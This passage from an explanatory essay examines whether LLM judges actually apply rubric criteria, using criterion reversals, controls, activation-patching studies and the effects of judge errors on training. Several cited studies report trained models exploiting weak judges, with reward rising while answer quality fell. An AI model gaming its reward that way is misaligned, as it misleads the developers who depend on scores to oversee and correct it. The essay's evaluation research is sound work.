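| The verdict depends on the criterion's text | It never reads the reply. It answers no if the criterion contains "no" or "not", and otherwise yes. |
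| The verdict moves in the right direction | It checks the reply for a dose, then reverses its answer if the criterion contains "no" or "not". |
| The verdict moves for changes of meaning in this criterion, and not for harmless edits | It understands every wording of the criterion, but takes any number followed by "mg" for a starting dose. |
| The judge applies the criterion correctly in general | It always recognizes a starting dose, but calls every polite reply empathetic. |
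| It would do so on other rubrics and in deployment | — |

If every reply in the test names a dose, the judge that never reads the reply is right about both the original criterion and the reversal. Replies without a dose reveal its error, because its verdict changes from yes to no when it should change from no to yes. The judge that reverses its answer whenever the criterion contains "not" gets all of these right. It fails only when an edit adds a negation but keeps the criterion's meaning, such as "the reply does not leave the starting dose unspecified". The judge that looks for "mg" handles that edit too, and fails only on unusual replies, such as one that gives a maximum dose but no starting dose.

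Harmless edits include changes to the other criteria in the rubric. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* states this as a formal condition. If J(x, c, R) is the verdict on criterion c when the judge receives it as part of rubric R, then

J(x, c, R) = J(x, c, R′)

for any two rubrics R and R′ that contain c. A judge that grades the dose more harshly when the rubric also mentions dangerous advice breaks this condition, even if it handles every rewording of the dose criterion well.

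Stronger claims also need more evidence. One clear effect above the baseline is enough to show that the verdict depends on the criterion's text, but no finite test can prove that a judge applies the criterion correctly in general. If a judge passes all 60 of 60 independent edits, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 3/60, or 5%. This assumes that the edits are a random sample of the cases the judge will handle, whereas testers tend to choose clear cases.

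Results from one rubric may not carry over to another. Weng and colleagues found that which judge was steadiest depended on the safety policy. Training a model on a judge's scores is an especially demanding use of the judge, because the model changes its responses in whatever way raises its score and may produce responses unlike any in the test.

### What else could explain a failure

One clear failure refutes the claim that a judge always follows its criterion. It doesn't show that the judge ignores the criterion, because a judge that uses it can still fail for several reasons.

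| Explanation | What went wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty edit | The edit left the right verdict unchanged | Have people grade the response under both versions without knowing the expected verdict |
| Redundant criterion | Another criterion still requires the same thing | Edit every criterion on the point |
| Ambiguous case | The criterion doesn't settle the verdict on this response | Keep only responses on which several people independently agree |
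| Unstable comparison | Candidate order or random variation outweighs the criterion | Run both orders several times |
| Conflict with knowledge | The edited criterion requires the judge to accept something it knows to be false | Repeat the edit with an invented fact that the judge can't know |
| Lack of skill | The judge can't tell whether the response meets the criterion | Repeat the edit on responses where the answer is obvious |

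Lack of skill can look very much like ignoring the criterion. Suppose a judge tries to follow the criterion every time but reads the reply correctly only 70% of the time, with independent errors. After a reversal, its verdict changes if it reads the reply correctly both times or wrongly both times, which has a probability of

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The judge seems to ignore the criterion on 42% of replies, although it uses the criterion on all of them. If the judge misread the same replies every time, its verdict would always change, and the misreadings would show up only as wrong verdicts.

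A judge can also reach the right conclusion and then report the opposite. Han and Kim describe a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response made up only of follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that the response fails the criterion's first step, but then gave the verdict that the response met the criterion. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation, so nobody can tell whether it made the same mistake. A tester can check for this problem by asking for the verdict in another format, such as "pass" and "fail" instead of "true" and "false".

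### What evidence from inside the model can add

Even after these controls, two judges can give the same verdicts for different reasons. One might check whether the reply names a dose. Another might rate the reply's overall quality, then reverse that rating when the criterion seems to reward something bad. If all the replies that name a dose are also the better ones, we can't tell these judges apart by editing the criterion. The difference doesn't matter if the judge will be used only on similar replies, but it does matter for a bad reply that names a dose.

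With open models, researchers can also examine the activations, which are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, traced how an error in a news summary reaches the rating in two open models trained for grading, Themis and Prometheus. GPT-4o put one error into each summary, such as a misspelling, a swapped name or a changed number, and recorded which words it had changed. The researchers used 200 pairs of clean and damaged summaries for each of eight kinds of error. They ran the judge on the damaged summary, but replaced the activations at one location with those from the clean summary. The effect of that location is

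effect = (X_patched − X_damaged) / (X_clean − X_damaged)

where X measures how the judge leans between ratings. Suppose the expected rating is 4.6 for the clean summary, 3.0 for the damaged one, and 4.2 after the replacement. The effect is then 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so restoring that one location undoes most of the damage.

Both judges have 32 layers. The early layers registered the error at the changed word. In Themis, layers 13 to 15 then moved this information to the end of the prompt, and later layers turned it into a rating, which first became readable at layer 26. Prometheus followed a similar path, with the steps more spread out. The general-purpose Llama model that Themis was made from already had much of this structure, so training it as a judge mostly adjusted that structure.

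This is good evidence that the error itself affected the rating through an orderly series of steps. But Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs on which the rating had changed, so their results don't explain why a judge misses an error. They also edited the summaries but not the judges' prompts, so a judge that penalizes false names under every criterion could show the same series of steps.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that researchers can read some information from a judge's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information. It provides evidence for the first two and leaves the third open. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the answer that looks better is the worse one, 50 open judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained on the same judges' activations,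 agreed with them 84.6% of the time.

Much of that gain may come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer gets 80% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. A judge can therefore give the wrong verdict even when its activations contain information that points to the right one. However, the probe learned to predict human preferences, not what a criterion requires. On two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, it did no better than the judges' own scores. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that a judge has information about the right verdict in its activations when it fails a criterion edit.

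The gap between Claude Haiku 4.5's explanation and its verdict could have a counterpart inside the model. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five open models judge the same items on a scale from 1 to 5 and with labels such as "yes" and "no". They found components that both formats share, followed by components specific to one format. They then gave a model a prompt asking it to rate an item that deserved the top score, and copied the shared components' activations into a run that would otherwise have answered "no". If the shared components contain the judgment, the answer should become "yes".

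In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer succeeded at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. Across all the models, the success rate was above 90% in only 6 of 24 combinations of model and task, and below 50% in 16. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failed transfers mainly to format-specific components, but acknowledge that the shared components might instead represent the judgment differently in each format. The evidence for a separate, stable judgment is therefore strong for one small model and mixed for the rest.

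None of these three experiments reversed a criterion. A more direct experiment would run a judge on the same reply under a criterion and its reversal, then copy the activations at the criterion's words from one run into the other. If this changes the verdict, the judge uses the information at that location. If a probe can tell the two criteria apart but copying the activations never changes the verdict, the judge represents the difference without using it. Without the probe, an unchanged verdict could also mean that the judge never represented the difference.

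### Judges that agree and are still wrong

Suppose a reply recommends starting with "12.5 to 25 mg". Three of five judges count this range as a specific dose and two don't, so 4 of the 10 possible pairs of judges agree. The developer then adds that a range counts, and all five judges count it, so every pair agrees. But if the physicians who labeled the reply wanted a single figure, the number of judges that match them has fallen from two to none.

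Chehbouni and colleagues describe this distinction using measurement theory. Random errors make a measurement unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. Low rerun disagreement, high invariance, and agreement between judges are all evidence of reliability, but judges who agree can all be making the same systematic error.

With Han and Kim's clarified rubrics, described earlier, the judges agreed more with each other on the news summaries (0.646, up from 0.577), but their agreement with the experts showed no clear increase. The 95% interval for the change in agreement with experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement remains possible. On HealthBench and a set of dialogues, the clarifications had no clear effect on either measure.

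Clarifying randomly chosen clauses barely affected agreement between judges, but it gave a higher correlation with experts (0.516) than clarifying the disputed clauses did (0.494). The difference is small, and its interval just reaches zero. Still, it is a reason not to choose rubric edits by how much they increase agreement between judges.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the model that rewrote the clauses was told only where the judges disagreed, not which reading the experts had in mind, so it may have chosen a clear reading that differed from theirs. The experts also rated the summaries under the original guidelines, so the judges might have followed the clarified rubric correctly without getting closer to those ratings. Testing this would require new human ratings made under the clarified rubric.

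### When the verdicts train a model

If editing a criterion changes few verdicts, it should also change little of what training rewards. The following calculation is an inference from that idea, with invented numbers. A developer has trained a chatbot to name a starting dose and now wants it to stop, so the developer reverses the criterion. Under the original criterion, the judge accepted 80% of replies that name a dose and 20% of those that don't. The incentive to name a dose was the difference, 0.6. After the reversal, each verdict changes with probability f, regardless of the reply. The acceptance rates become

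with a dose: 0.8(1 − f) + 0.2f

without a dose: 0.2(1 − f) + 0.8f

and the incentive is 0.6(1 − 2f). If f is 0.2, the incentive is 0.36. The rubric now forbids naming a dose, but training still rewards it at 60% of the original strength. At f = 0.5 there is no incentive either way, and only above that does training push in the direction the developer wants.

Real changes are unlikely to be spread this evenly, and a few can matter a great deal. GRPO, a common training method, encourages responses that score above the average for the same prompt. Suppose eight responses average 0.5, and one of them scores 0.6, including 0.2 for naming a dose when it doesn't name one. Correcting that verdict lowers the response's score to 0.4 and the average to 0.475, so training would discourage the response instead of encouraging it. But if the judge gave all eight responses the same undeserved credit, the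 error would cancel out.

No one appears to have measured how many verdicts change when a criterion is edited and then trained models under both versions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The trained model scored 37.2% on held-out HealthBench conversations, whether or not the training rubrics included criteria about mistakes to avoid. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The calculation predicts the two equal scores if the judge rarely acted on the criteria about mistakes. But Gunjal and colleagues suggest that these model-written criteria may have been too vague to penalize real faults. Particular behaviors could also have changed without affecting the total score.

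*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that don't reason before answering learned to exploit those judges. Models trained against reasoning judges also improved according to a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. This is consistent with better judges giving better incentives, but the experiment didn't measure whether the reasoning judges were more sensitive to their criteria.

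Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, combined a response edit with training. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of them and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their awards. The required content therefore made a difference of only 11 and 25 percentage points. (If GPT-5.5 left some of it in place, the true difference is larger.)

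When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on these judges' verdicts, its reward rose while its scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. A plausible reason is that, as the deletion test showed, a response could earn the credit without the content. But they didn't train a comparison model on a judge that had passed the test, so other faults in the reward may have contributed.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the best evidence that testers can predict what training will encourage. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, first with the usual weighted sum of criteria and then with their own method, ProRubric, which groups related criteria and gives credit only if a response meets every criterion in the group. They then trained Qwen3-4B on each reward and scored its answers on physician-written criteria that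 the training hadn't used, a measure they call appropriateness.

| Change in reward, or result after training | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Appropriateness after training | 26.0 | 36.8 |

A harmless paraphrase changed either reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, an answer could therefore score much higher after losing its key advice and mentioning one more item. Training on the weighted sum raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. ProRubric penalized the bad edits more and prevented part of the fall.

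Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the judge may not have been the main problem. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still produce a reward that barely depends on the most important one, if the rubric lets a response make up the lost points on other criteria. Before training, a developer should check how an edit changes the total reward as well as the verdict on the edited criterion.
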